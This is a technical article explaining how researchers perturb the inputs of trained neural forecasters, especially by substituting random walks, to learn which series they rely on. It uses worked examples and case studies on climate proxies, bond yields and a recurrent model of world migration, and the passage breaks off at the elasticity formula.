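# Perturbing the inputs of neural forecasters to learn what they rely on

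## Neural forecasters and the question of what they rely on

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts future values of one or more time series from past values. Economists use these networks to forecast inflation and output, hydrologists to forecast river levels, and epidemiologists to forecast case counts. Researchers cannot tell which series a forecast depends on by reading the network's weights, the many numbers set during training. Instead, they alter one of the trained network's inputs, keep the weights fixed, and measure how the forecast changes. A deliberate change to an input of a trained model is called a *perturbation*.

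Perturbing the inputs takes little computing and no access to the inside of the network, but it is easy to read too much into the results. If a forecast of economic growth changes when an analyst alters the interest rate series, the network is responding to that series. This does not show that interest rates improve the forecast, much less that they affect the economy.

### The forecasting task

An *input series* is one variable over time as the forecaster receives it, also called a *feature* or *covariate* in machine-learning papers. The forecaster receives only a recent stretch of each series, the *window*, and returns predictions for the steps that follow. The *horizon* of a prediction is how many steps ahead it is. The *lag* of an input value is how many steps it comes before the forecast, so yesterday's reading has lag 1 in a forecast of today's temperature. With $C$ input series, a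 window of $L$ steps and predictions up to $H$ steps ahead for one target series, the forecaster is a function $f$ that turns $C \times L$ numbers into $H$ numbers.

The models in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), for example, receive five hourly series: the opening, highest, lowest and closing price of an asset, and its trading volume. In the long-range version, the model uses 96 hours of these series, or 480 numbers, to predict the closing price for each of the next 24 hours. Asking what such a model relies on means asking both which of the five series matter and which of the 96 hours matter.

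Training examples come from sliding the window along the record one step at a time, so neighbouring examples share nearly all their values. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) describes the resulting samples as strongly dependent. Ten thousand windows hold much less independent evidence than ten thousand separate cases would, so a perturbation's average effect over windows is less certain than their number suggests. Most recent models produce all $H$ predictions in a single pass. The alternative is to predict one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in as input. Errors then accumulate, and the effect of a perturbation spreads in the same way, because a change in the first prediction changes the input to the second.

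To score forecasts, analysts compare them with what happened. A common measure is the root mean squared error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value and $\hat y_i$ the forecast. It has the same units as the outcome, and squaring gives big misses extra weight: two forecasts that miss by 1 and by 7 have an RMSE of 5, although the average miss is 4. More generally a *loss* $L(y, \hat y)$ is any function that scores a forecast against the truth, with lower values better. The choice can affect the verdict on an input. Petneházi (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, measured the importance of inputs once by goodness of fit and once by how often the model got the direction of change right, and warned that the two need not pick out the same variables.

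### Recurrent networks and their memory

Much of the perturbation work on economic and social series uses recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads the window one time step after another and carries a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, with one input series and a hidden state of a single number $z_t$, the rule is

$$z_t = \tanh(a\,z_{t-1} + b\,x_t), \qquad \hat y = v\,z_t,$$

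where $a$, $b$ and $v$ are weights and $\tanh$ squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights apply at every step. At the end of the window the network computes its forecast from the hidden state alone, so whatever the state has not retained is lost to the forecast. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years*, call this a memory bottleneck: the state has finite capacity, and a long window may hold more relevant history than fits.

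Plain recurrent networks are also hard to train over long windows. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, traced the difficulty to the correction signal that training sends backwards through time, which tends to grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps. A further trouble is that one incoming weight has to serve for storing some inputs and for ignoring others, so training pulls it in opposite directions. Their remedy, the LSTM, adds a separate memory cell and puts *gates* on it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever passes through, and the network computes it afresh at each step from the current inputs and its own previous output. The 1997 design had an input gate and an output gate. The form now in general use has a forget gate as well, and its memory $m_t$ follows

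$$m_t = \text{forget}_t \odot m_{t-1} + \text{input}_t \odot \text{new}_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\text{new}_t$ is a candidate value computed from the current inputs and the previous output. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, the cell keeps its old content and the current observation leaves almost no trace. With the values reversed, the new observation overwrites the old content. The output gate then controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state.

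### Why the weights do not answer the question

The weights of a linear model show how its own predictions depend on its inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) gives the textbook example of a regression of investment on interest rates. A single coefficient gives the change in predicted investment for each unit change in the interest rate, other things equal, and it is the same at any time and in any state of the economy.

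The small recurrent network above already breaks this. Take the input value $k$ steps before the end of the window and ask how much the forecast changes when that value changes slightly. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{t-k}} = v\,b\,a^{k}\; s_t\, s_{t-1} \cdots s_{t-k},$$

where $s_t$ is the slope of the $\tanh$ curve at the point where the network happens to be at step $t$. Without the squashing function all the slopes would equal 1, and anyone could work out the effect from the weights $v$, $b$ and $a$. With it, the slopes depend on the data. The slope is 1 when the argument of $\tanh$ is 0 and about 0.07 when the argument is 2, so the same weight can have fourteen times the effect on one day that it has on another, from a single step. An LSTM compounds this because its gates depend on all the inputs together: the effect of today's unemployment figure may hinge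 on today's interest rate. And a practical network has many hidden units, whose contributions to the forecast add up or cancel.

In 1991, Garson proposed estimating each input's importance from the network's weights, by dividing the hidden-to-output weights among the inputs. However, the size of a weight can mislead even in a linear model. Suppose two input series are identical and the forecaster computes $x_1 - x_2$. Both weights are large, but the inputs cancel on every window, so the forecast is always zero.

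### The experiment and its two measurements

The basic experiment has the same form whatever the network. Take a trained forecaster and keep its weights fixed. Run it on a real window $x$. Then change one input series $j$, leave the others, and run it again on the perturbed window $\tilde x$. The *response* is the difference between the two forecasts:

$$\Delta_j = f(\tilde x) - f(x).$$

If the forecaster predicts 24 steps ahead, the response is a list of 24 differences, one for each horizon. The change to the input may shift the value at one time step by a fixed amount (a *shock*), add noise, shuffle the values, or replace the whole series with an artificial one such as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step.

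Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the same difference as a step from a "base case" to a "sensitivity case". The total change between the two cases is the sum of one term for each input alone and further terms for pairs and larger groups, and they show that an analyst who changes only one input at a time misses these further terms. If a model multiplies two inputs that both start at zero, raising either one by 1 has no effect. Raising both by 1 has an effect of 1, all of it in the pair term. A forecaster can therefore depend heavily on both inputs even if changing either one alone has no effect.

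The other measurement brings in the true outcomes. The *error increase* is the rise in average loss under the perturbation:

$$\text{EI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(\tilde x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(x))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over cases. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use this formula as the common core of a family of methods that differ only in how they produce $\tilde x$. Some researchers prefer a ratio. In Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, "model reliance" is the loss with the input scrambled divided by the loss with it intact, so that 2 means the loss doubles and 1 means no reliance. A ratio below 1 can occur too, for instance when a model treats an input as positively related to the outcome and the true relation is negative.

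Response and error increase can point in opposite directions. Say the forecast is 102, a perturbation moves it to 105, and the true value turns out to be 106. The response is 3, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 1. For squared error a line of algebra connects the two quantities:

$$\text{EI}_j = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_j^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_j\,(y - f(x))\big].$$

When the response is unrelated to the forecaster's existing errors, the last term vanishes and the error increase equals the average squared response. The error increase then measures only how far the forecast moved, even though it looks like evidence about the world because it uses real outcomes.

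### Two roots

Perturbing a forecaster's inputs descends partly from *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs. According to Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) in *Position Paper*, sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers made it possible to run simulations many times. The simplest design changes one input at a time from a baseline, and the Morris method of 1991 repeats such steps from many starting points. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting machine-learning models is sensitivity analysis under another name, and that its practitioners have reinvented older tools without credit. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) treats the two fields as separate, partly because they handle the distribution of the inputs differently. This difference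 matters for forecasters. An engineer can often set the inputs of a physical simulation independently of each other, but a network learns from series that moved together, and its output for combinations absent from the training data need not reflect anything real.

The other origin is a procedure from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on a prediction, and Breiman called it "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. Breiman proposed taking the cases left out of a tree's training, shuffling the values of one variable among them, running them down the tree, and recording how much the forest's error rate rose. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest given only that issue had an error of 4.3 percent,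 about the same as with all 16.

Similar methods for neural networks appeared slightly earlier. Fisher and colleagues cite several papers from 1997 to 1999 that added noise to a network's inputs and measured the effect on its accuracy. Petneházi later applied Breiman's shuffle to LSTMs and similar recurrent forecasters, but cautioned that the scores of separate variables are not additive. If several inputs encode the same information, summing their scores does not give the importance of that information, so Petneházi used the largest score in the group.

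### Four claims

A perturbation result may serve as support for any of four claims about an input series:

- The output responds to the input: altering the series alters this model's forecast.
- The input improves accuracy: the real series brings forecasts closer to the truth.
- Other equally good models use it: the reliance is not a quirk of one trained network.
- It causes the outcome: changing the variable in the world would change what happens.

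A nonzero response settles whether the output responds, for the windows and the perturbation that the analyst tried.

Whether an input contributes to accuracy is harder to determine, even when the error increase has been measured. Ewald and colleagues show this with the forecaster $x_1 - x_2$, whose two inputs are identical and have variance 1. If the outcome is noise with variance 1, unrelated to either input, the forecast is always zero and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ stops the inputs from cancelling and raises the error to 3. The increase of 2 equals the average squared response, even though $x_1$ carries no information about the outcome. An input can also be informative and produce no error increase. If it affects only how widely the outcome scatters, the best possible forecaster under squared error ignores it, so the error increase is zero.

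Breiman's diabetes data show a milder form of the problem. Shuffling made variable 8 look like the second most important input, after variable 2. Yet a forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7 percent, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4 percent, because the two variables carry some of the same information. The full forest relied on variable 8, but a forecaster built without it might have lost very little accuracy.

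For the same reason, one network's reliance is weak evidence about other networks. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models may fit a data set almost equally well while using entirely different inputs. They propose reporting the highest and lowest reliance among all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen benchmark. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between an input's importance to one fixed model, to the models that a training procedure tends to produce, and to the best possible predictor. Only the fixed model's reliance can be studied without further training.

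According to Scholbeck and colleagues, a predictive model alone cannot show whether an input changes the actual outcome, however accurate the model is. The analyst has to add assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables influence which. García-García and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly predicts more crime where there are more police, because cities send officers to troubled districts. Lowering the police numbers in that model's input lowers its crime forecast.

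## Replacing an input series with a random walk

One way to perturb an input series is to remove it. Most networks cannot run with missing inputs, so another series has to replace it, such as a random walk. Random walks drift up and down much as exchange rates, bond yields and population totals do, but a randomly generated walk has no connection with the outcome. If the forecast hardly changes when a walk replaces the interest rate, the network was making little use of the interest rate's recent movements. A large change is harder to interpret, because the walk itself causes part of it.

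### Generating the walk and feeding it in

Write $x_1, \dots, x_L$ for the real values of the input series in the window and $x_0$ for the value just before the window begins. The replacement series is

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad r_0 = x_0,$$

where each step $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s$. The procedure is:

1. Estimate $s$ from the training data, as the variance of the differences between consecutive values of the real series.
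2. Start at $x_0$ and add $L$ random steps to get one walk.
3. Apply to the walk whatever transformations the analyst applies to the real series before it enters the network.
4. Run the trained network with the walk in place of the real series and every other input unchanged, and record the response.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new walks, perhaps a hundred times, and average.

The matching in the first two steps follows a rule from the statisticians McShane and Wyner's *Rejoinder* (2011) to critics of a study of past temperatures. They argued that simulated data should share the key features of the real data if findings from the simulations are to carry over. They first compared the correlation between each value and the next.

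Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Many economic forecasters receive growth rates instead of levels, and the period-to-period changes of a random walk are white noise, or independent draws. A random walk in the price level therefore enters such a network as white noise in the inflation rate. Feeding a random walk directly into the inflation input is a different test, because the inflation rate then wanders without limit.

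The averaging in step 5 also needs care. Take a linear forecaster with weights $w_1, \dots, w_L$ on this input, and write $n_t = \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$ for the accumulated random steps, so that $r_t = x_0 + n_t$. The response is

$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t\,(x_0 - x_t) \;+\; \sum_t w_t\, n_t .$$

Replacing the input with a random walk starting at $x_0$ removes the real changes since $x_0$ and adds artificial ones, and both affect the forecast. In a linear network, the effect of the artificial changes averages to zero over many draws, so the average response equals the response from a single run with the input frozen at $x_0$. To keep the walks' contribution, the analyst has to average the squared or absolute responses. In a nonlinear network, the two effects do not separate exactly, but positive and negative responses still tend to cancel, so it is worth reporting the signed average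 and the average size separately.

The starting point also matters, because a walk that begins at $x_0$ preserves the recent level of the series. If unemployment has stood near 8 percent for a year, the walk begins near 8 percent too, and a network that uses only the rough level will respond little. Starting the walk at a random value from the training data removes the level as well, but creates a sudden jump at the edge of the window.

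### Adding a walk instead

An analyst can also keep the real series and add a random walk $n_t$ that starts from zero, giving the input $x_t + n_t$. The noise obscures the real information but does not remove it. In the linear case, the response is $\sum_t w_t n_t$, which does not depend on the real values.

Adding a random walk to the real series lets the analyst adjust the size of the perturbation. With small steps the perturbed window stays close to the real one, and the analyst can watch the response grow as the steps get larger. With very small steps the test amounts to measuring a slope, which *Deep learning four decades of human migration* (Gaskin and Abel, 2025) does for a recurrent network of world migration. Replacement can't be scaled down this way, because it removes the real series entirely. It suits asking what the forecast would be without the series' recent history, while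 adding a walk suits asking how far errors in the series would carry through to the forecast.

### Zeros, means, noise and borrowed series

The most systematic list of alternatives comes from *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020), a framework for explaining individual predictions of time-series models. It cuts a series into slices and replaces some of them with the matching parts of a replacement series. It offers six choices for the replacement series, most of them based on a reference set of real series such as the test data.

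| Replacement series | Value at time step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 |
| Local mean | the average of the $t$-th values across the reference set |
| Global mean | the average of all values in the reference set |
| Local noise | a normal draw with the mean and variance of the $t$-th values |
| Global noise | a normal draw with the mean and variance of all values |
| Another case | the $t$-th value of a randomly chosen reference series |

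Their experiments used classifiers, which assign a whole recording to a category, and not everything carries over to forecasting. In recordings of a hand gesture, the tenth time step captures roughly the same part of the movement each time, so the local mean has a recognisable shape. A forecaster's windows overlap, so nearly every value appears in every position, and the local and global means are almost the same unless the windows line up with the calendar.

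Replacing values with zeros is the crudest choice. If the data are not centred, zero may be far from any recorded value, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn of large jumps where the replaced slice meets its neighbours. If the analyst has subtracted the training mean, zero is the mean, so the replacement is milder. In both cases, a constant removes information cleanly because it contains no movement, but the network may never have received such an input in training, which Mujkanovic and colleagues note can distort the result.

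A series borrowed from another case avoids this because it has real structure and stays within the range of the data. But the response then depends on the contrast between two particular windows, and the borrowed one may happen to resemble the original. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over several borrowed series, ten in their experiments. They cite earlier tests by Guillemé and others in which borrowed series gave explanations at least as faithful to the model as constants did, and often more so. When the borrowed series differ greatly from each other, however, results vary from run to run, and Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend constants or noise instead. This problem is acute for trending data, since a window of price levels from 1990 is a poor substitute for one from 2020. Borrowing at random across all windows is close to shuffling the input.

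A random walk falls between noise and a borrowed series. It is artificial, so the analyst knows that its movements are unrelated to the target, but its neighbouring values lie close together, as they do in most economic data. White noise jumps about from one time step to the next. Both belong to one family,

$$r_t = \phi\, r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

known as first-order autoregressive or AR(1) series. Setting $\phi = 0$ gives white noise and $\phi = 1$ gives a random walk. Values in between give series that wander but keep returning towards their mean.

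For some models, the choice of replacement hardly matters. *LOTUS* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that answers written questions about a signal and was trained partly on forecasting. When the model had to recognise a person's activity from motion sensors, its accuracy was 58.4 percent with the real signal, 26.9 percent with the signal shuffled, 26.5 percent with Gaussian noise and 32.2 percent with zeros. Always naming the most common activity would have given 28.3 percent. On classifying sleep stages, all three replacements lowered accuracy from 70.5 percent to 45.2, against 45.3 for always naming the most common stage. However, these tests destroyed the whole signal, which left little room for the replacements to differ in effect. The choice can decide the outcome when an analyst replaces one input among several and compares the inputs with each other.

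### Levels and changes

Consider a linear forecaster with two inputs, each with a window of ten time steps:

$$\hat y = 0.5\,a_9 + 0.5\,a_{10} \;-\; b_9 + b_{10}.$$

The forecaster uses the recent *level* of input A (the average of its last two values) and the latest *change* in input B. Which input does it rely on more?

Add a random walk with step variance $s$ to A. The response is

$$0.5\,n_9 + 0.5\,n_{10} = (\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_9) + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{10},$$

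and since the steps are independent, its variance is $9s + 0.25s = 9.25s$. Now add the walk to B instead. The response is $n_{10} - n_9 = \varepsilon_{10}$, with variance $s$. By this test the forecaster is about nine times as sensitive to A as to B.

We then repeat the test with white noise of the same average variance. The walk's variance at time step $t$ is $ts$, which averages $5.5s$ over the ten steps. White noise with this variance gives a response variance of $0.25 \times 5.5s + 0.25 \times 5.5s = 2.75s$ for A and $5.5s + 5.5s = 11s$ for B, so B now looks four times as important as A.

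Both tests use the same forecaster and the same average amount of noise, but the noise varies over different time scales. A random walk strays far from its starting point but changes little from one time step to the next, so it disturbs a forecaster that uses levels and barely affects one that uses changes. White noise changes a lot at every step, and averaging just two neighbouring values halves its variance.

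AR(1) noise shows where the ranking turns over. If the noise has constant variance $v$ and a correlation of $\phi$ between neighbouring values, the response variances are

$$\text{A: } \tfrac12 v\,(1+\phi), \qquad \text{B: } 2v\,(1-\phi).$$

They are equal at $\phi = 0.6$. With noise any smoother than that, A comes out ahead; with noise any rougher, B does.

Replacing the series changes the numbers again because it also removes the real movements. Suppose the real inputs behave like independent random walks with step variance $s$, and every replacement is centred on the last value before the window. The average squared responses are then as follows.

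| Perturbation | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random walk | 9.25s | 1s |
| Add white noise | 2.75s | 11s |
| Freeze at the last value before the window | 9.25s | 1s |
| Replace with a random walk | 18.5s | 2s |
| Replace with white noise | 12s | 12s |

Replacing an input with a random walk gives figures twice as large as freezing it, because half of the response now comes from the artificial series. Replacing it with white noise makes the two inputs look equally important. That tie is a coincidence of these weights, but it shows how much of a replacement result can come from the series the analyst chose.

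All the rows describe the forecaster correctly. If the real inputs behave like random walks, the walk gives the more useful ranking, because it moves each input as that input usually moves, and A does account for more of the variation in the forecasts. White noise would be the better choice for an analyst worried about reporting errors that are unrelated from one month to the next, which would distort the forecasts mostly through B. A ranking of inputs should therefore state the type of noise used, and a ranking that holds under both walks and white noise is much safer than one that holds under only one of them.

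### How far the walk strays

After $t$ steps, a random walk has variance $ts$, where $s$ is the variance of one step, so its typical distance from the starting point is $\sqrt{t}$ times the typical step. By the end of a 96-hour window with hourly steps, that distance is nearly ten times the typical step. Many real series don't drift that far, because something pulls them back toward a usual level.

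*A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies* (McShane and Wyner, 2011) reports a correlation of nearly 0.6 between one year's average Northern Hemisphere land temperature and the next. If a series has variance $v$ and neighbouring values have correlation $\rho$, its year-to-year changes have a variance of about $2v(1-\rho)$, or $0.8v$ here. A random walk with steps of that variance has a variance of $40v$ after 50 years. Its root-mean-square distance from its starting point is then more than six of the original series' standard deviations, which would typically put it at a level the real temperature has never reached. A random walk can match the step size or the overall spread of such a series, but not both.

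A walk that strays this far takes the network outside its training range, where its output may be meaningless. The size of the perturbation can also change how the inputs rank. Suppose one input enters the forecast as $\tanh(x)$ and another as $0.3x$. Moving each from 0 to 1 changes the forecast by 0.76 and 0.3, so the $\tanh$ input looks more important. Moving each from 0 to 5 changes it by 1.0 and 1.5, which reverses the order. A walk that strays far enough may push a recurrent network's $\tanh$ functions and gates to their limits, after which straying further has little effect.

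The growing variance also gives more weight to later time steps than to earlier ones. If input A's two weights in the linear example are moved from the last two values of the window to the first two, without changing their size, the response variance falls from $9.25s$ to $1.25s$, because the walk has barely moved by then. A walk that starts at the beginning of the window therefore understates reliance on old values. White noise with constant variance would give the same response variance for both positions.

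One partial remedy is to replace the walk with an AR(1) series whose $\phi$ is a little below 1. This keeps the smoothness but limits the spread. With $\phi = 0.95$, for example, the variance levels off at about $10s$. For a series that cannot be negative, such as trading volume, the analyst can generate the walk in logarithms. Another option is to rescale each finished walk to the mean and standard deviation of the real window. This keeps the walk in range, but it leaves those two statistics of the real series in the input. Mujkanovic and colleagues include a separate test that alters only a series' mean and standard deviation, because a model may base its prediction on them. Some models rescale their inputs themselves. Do and colleagues normalise each series to mean 0 and variance 1 before it enters the network. In a model of that kind, the starting point and step size of a walk have no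 effect, and only its shape matters.

Even a random walk with the right scale may not look much like the series it replaces. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series*, Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024) examined benchmarks for programs that search a long series for recurring patterns. Researchers often build these benchmarks by planting real patterns in random-walk data, which often makes the patterns trivial to find because the program only has to tell random from non-random data. A neural forecaster trained on series with weekly or yearly cycles may likewise react to the missing cycle, regardless of the walk's other properties.

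### Walks that correlate by chance

Two independent random walks are often strongly correlated. Over any given stretch, each tends to drift up or down, so the two move either together or in opposite directions. A long walk contains many values but few independent movements. Statisticians have studied this problem since Yule's work of 1926. In 1974, Granger and Newbold regressed simulated random walks on other independent walks, and a standard test at the 5 percent level found a relationship about three-quarters of the time.

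McShane and Wyner drew 1,000 pairs of independent walks, each 149 time steps long, and found that the correlations varied widely and were often large. In theory, the correlation between two long independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, compared with 0.08 for white noise series of length 149.

In a perturbation test, the walk may by chance follow the series it is meant to replace, or the outcome. The response or the error increase from that draw will then be too small. A network with fixed weights cannot learn the coincidence, so the effect averages out over many draws, but not over many windows cut from the same walk. An analyst who generates one walk for a thirty-year record and cuts it into thousands of windows has made only one draw. Starting a new walk for each window avoids this problem and also stops the variance from building up over the whole record.

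If the analyst retrains the model on the artificial series, averaging no longer helps, because the fitting procedure can select walks that follow the outcome by chance.

### Random walks in place of climate records

Few published studies put a random walk into a trained forecaster. Zeros, noise and shuffling are more common. McShane and Wyner ran the most detailed experiment that replaces real series with random walks, but they retrained the model each time.

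Thermometer records go back only to about 1850, so climate scientists estimate earlier temperatures from *proxies*, natural records such as tree rings and lake sediments. McShane and Wyner used 1,138 proxy series to predict the annual Northern Hemisphere land temperature from 1850 to 1998. They held out each of the 120 possible blocks of 30 consecutive years in turn, fitted a model to the other 119 years, predicted the held-out temperatures and computed the RMSE. Their model was the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, so it can be used with far more inputs than years.

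They then repeated the exercise with 1,138 artificial series in place of the proxies. With white noise, the Lasso kept very few inputs and did about as well as predicting the average temperature. AR(1) series with $\phi$ of 0.25 or 0.4, the usual benchmarks in climate research, did worse than the real proxies. Random walks did substantially better than the real proxies, with a lower average error and less variation between blocks. So did AR(1) series whose $\phi$ values came from the proxies.

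The random walks contained no information about temperature. McShane and Wyner explain that temperature is strongly autocorrelated, so it can be predicted over short spans from its recent level. Among more than a thousand walks, some will follow the temperature closely over the 119 years by chance, and because walks and temperature both change slowly, those walks will often stay close to it within the gap. In their view, the proxies failed to reach statistical significance against a demanding benchmark.

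Critics replied that the benchmark was too demanding. One published *Discussion of* the paper (2011) applied the same test to thermometer readings with roughly as much noise added as the proxies have. These series contained temperature information, but they also failed to beat the random walks. Failing the test therefore does not show that a series is uninformative. A second *Discussion of* the paper (2011) added that when random series beat predictors known to be useful, the fitting method, here the Lasso, should be re-examined.

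The criticism seems right about what the test can establish. Better forecasts with the input series than with a set of random walks are good evidence that the series carry information, but worse forecasts are weak evidence that they carry none. Because the model can adapt to whatever inputs it receives, the experiment tests whether the series improve accuracy, not how strongly one trained network responds to them.

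McShane and Wyner quote a 2007 objection by Ammann and Wahl to earlier work of this kind. Ammann and Wahl argued that noise that copies the full autocorrelation of the proxies also copies some of the climate signal, because the slow movements of the proxies are partly climate. The objection is weaker against a plain random walk, which takes at most a step size and a starting level from the real series. But it does limit the rule that artificial series should resemble real ones, because the more features an analyst copies, the less information the replacement removes.

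### A control with random series in a bond-yield study

In *Long short-term memory networks and laglasso for bond yield forecasting*, Nunes, Gerding and colleagues (2020) used random replacements to check an explanation of an LSTM's internal signals. They trained LSTMs to forecast the yield on ten-year euro government bonds from daily data for 1999 to 2017. They then recorded the values inside the memory cells of a small three-unit LSTM and tried to explain them with outside information by fitting a Lasso to each signal, using 159 economic and market series at six lags each. The series with the largest weight was the price of a futures contract on 30-year German government bonds.

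With 159 candidate series, the Lasso could fit well by chance. To test this, Nunes and colleagues replaced the series with the same number of Gaussian random variables, refitted the Lasso, and repeated this a hundred times. They compared the resulting errors with the error from the real series and concluded that chance could not explain the real result.

The replacement was made in the Lasso, not in the inputs of the LSTM. The LSTM received only past values of the ten-year yield, so its forecasts could not have depended on the 159 other series. The control supports only the claim that the network's internal signals move together with other market data. That is unsurprising, since the 159 series included the yields on 5-year and 30-year bonds, which move closely with the ten-year yield.

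The control is also weaker than it looks. Nunes and colleagues do not describe their random variables as walks, and if they were independent draws, as the wording suggests, each value was unrelated to the one before. Bond yields change slowly, and so did much of what the LSTM stored about them. Independent noise cannot follow a slow signal for long, so almost any slowly changing series would do better, even one unrelated to bonds. In McShane and Wyner's experiment, white noise did no better than a constant, while random walks beat the real data. A hundred sets of 159 random walks, with steps matched to the real series, would have been a harder test of whether the explanation was due to chance.

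## How a recurrent model of world migration responds to its inputs

Differentiation also gives the slope that a very small random walk measures. Gaskin and Abel used it on a recurrent network that estimates how many people move between each pair of countries every year. Their 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026, ranks the network's inputs by *elasticity*, the relative change in output per small relative change in an input. Life expectancy and mortality had the highest elasticities, and data on conflict and refugees had the lowest.

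The elasticity of an input is zero wherever the input is zero, and most countries have no conflict deaths in most years. The low ranking of conflict deaths therefore doesn't show that the network's forecasts depend little on wars.

Besides calculating elasticities, Gaskin and Abel perturb only the migrant numbers at the start of the record, which they draw at random to estimate the uncertainty of their results. The preprint contains no test in which a random walk replaces an input.

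### A model of past flows

Migration statistics are poor even in rich countries. In 2005 Germany reported 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland recorded 12,300 departures to Germany. For most of the world the main source is the United Nations' table of *migrant stocks*, the number of people born in one country and living in another. The table appears at five-year intervals, so it does not show when people moved within each interval. The network fills this gap by estimating how many people born in country $i$ moved from country $j$ to country $k$ in each year from 1990 to 2023, across 230 countries and regions.

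The model mainly uses the conditions of a given year to estimate that same year's flows, and Gaskin and Abel mention forecasting only as a later use. The mathematics of perturbation is the same as for a forecaster, but the inputs may play a different role. For instance, the change in the number of refugees during a year is close to a count of some of that year's migrants. This figure is available to a model that reconstructs the year, but not to one that forecasts it a year ahead.

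The network receives 18 kinds of input, or covariates:

| Group | Covariates |
|---|---|
| Population | total population, life expectancy, birth rate, death rate |
| Economy | GDP per person, GDP growth, trade between the countries |
| Ties and distance | distance, religious similarity, linguistic similarity, EU membership, colonial history |
| Conflict | conflict deaths, refugee stock, change in refugee stock |
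| Migrants | migrant stock, whether the migrants are natives of the origin, whether they are natives of the destination |

Many of these inputs enter two or three times, with separate values for the country of birth, the origin and the destination, so the network takes more than thirty numbers per year for each combination of countries. Some of the numbers are estimates. GDP figures for South Sudan before its independence in 2011 come from extrapolating backwards at Sudan's growth rate, and the figure for Western Sahara is Morocco's GDP per person.

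### Two kinds of memory

In each year $t$ the network computes

$$(\log T_t,\; z_{t+1}) = u(x_t, z_t),$$

where $x_t$ holds the covariates, $T_t$ is the estimated flow and $z_t$ is the hidden state. The hidden state is a list of 100 numbers that starts at zero in 1990. Gaskin and Abel argue that a model without memory would treat people as acting only on the present state of the world, although a crisis some years back may still affect a decision to leave. They tried hidden states of 0, 1, 25 and 100 numbers on withheld data, and the largest did best.

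The migrant stocks are a second memory. They change by simple bookkeeping:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + \text{births} - \text{deaths} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures},$$

where births add only to the native-born stock of a country. Because the United Nations supplies stocks only every few years, the network's own estimated flows update them in between, and the updated stocks go back in as inputs for the next year. Raising one country's conflict deaths in 1995 would therefore change the flow estimates for 1996 and later by two routes, through the hidden state and through the number of migrants already living abroad.

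### Training and tests

Nobody has a complete table of flows to train on, so Gaskin and Abel adjusted the network until sums of its flows matched the available records: changes in UN stocks over five years, net migration for about 30 countries and territories, mainly European statistics on flows between pairs of countries, and estimates from Facebook location data for 2019 to 2022. Many different flow tables could match these records about equally well. To see how much this matters, Gaskin and Abel trained 15 networks and ran each with 100 random draws of the initial stocks, which gave 1,500 versions of the table. The published estimate is the average of these versions, with the standard deviation as its uncertainty.

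The ensemble can also help check whether other good models use the same inputs. If an input ranks high in all 15 networks, its rank is not an accident of one training run. This check is limited because the networks share their design, covariates and training data.

To test accuracy, Gaskin and Abel withheld 20 percent of the corridors (origin-destination pairs) from training. The correlation between estimated and recorded flows was about 95 percent on the training corridors and 80 percent on the withheld ones. This shows that the network can generalize to unfamiliar pairs of countries. The test does not measure how well it predicts later years, because the withheld corridors cover the same period as the training corridors.

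Gaskin and Abel also compared the network with older methods that infer flows from changes in stocks. According to the preprint, the network does significantly better everywhere except on one set of UN figures, which some of the older methods match by construction. The detailed results in their supplement are a little more mixed. On Eurostat's counts of flows, mostly within Europe, the network's correlation was 0.83, against 0.68 for the best older method. On counts of migrants to and from Latin American countries, it was 0.55, while two older methods reached 0.62.

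All of these results concern the model as a whole. The elasticities show only whether the output responds to an input. The preprint does not report how much accuracy falls without a particular covariate, so it offers no evidence that life expectancy, or any other single input, improves the estimates.

### The elasticity and the ranking

For an input $x$ and an estimated flow $T$, the preprint defines the elasticity as

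$$\nu = \left|\frac{x}{T}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial \log T}{\partial x}\right|\,|x| .$$

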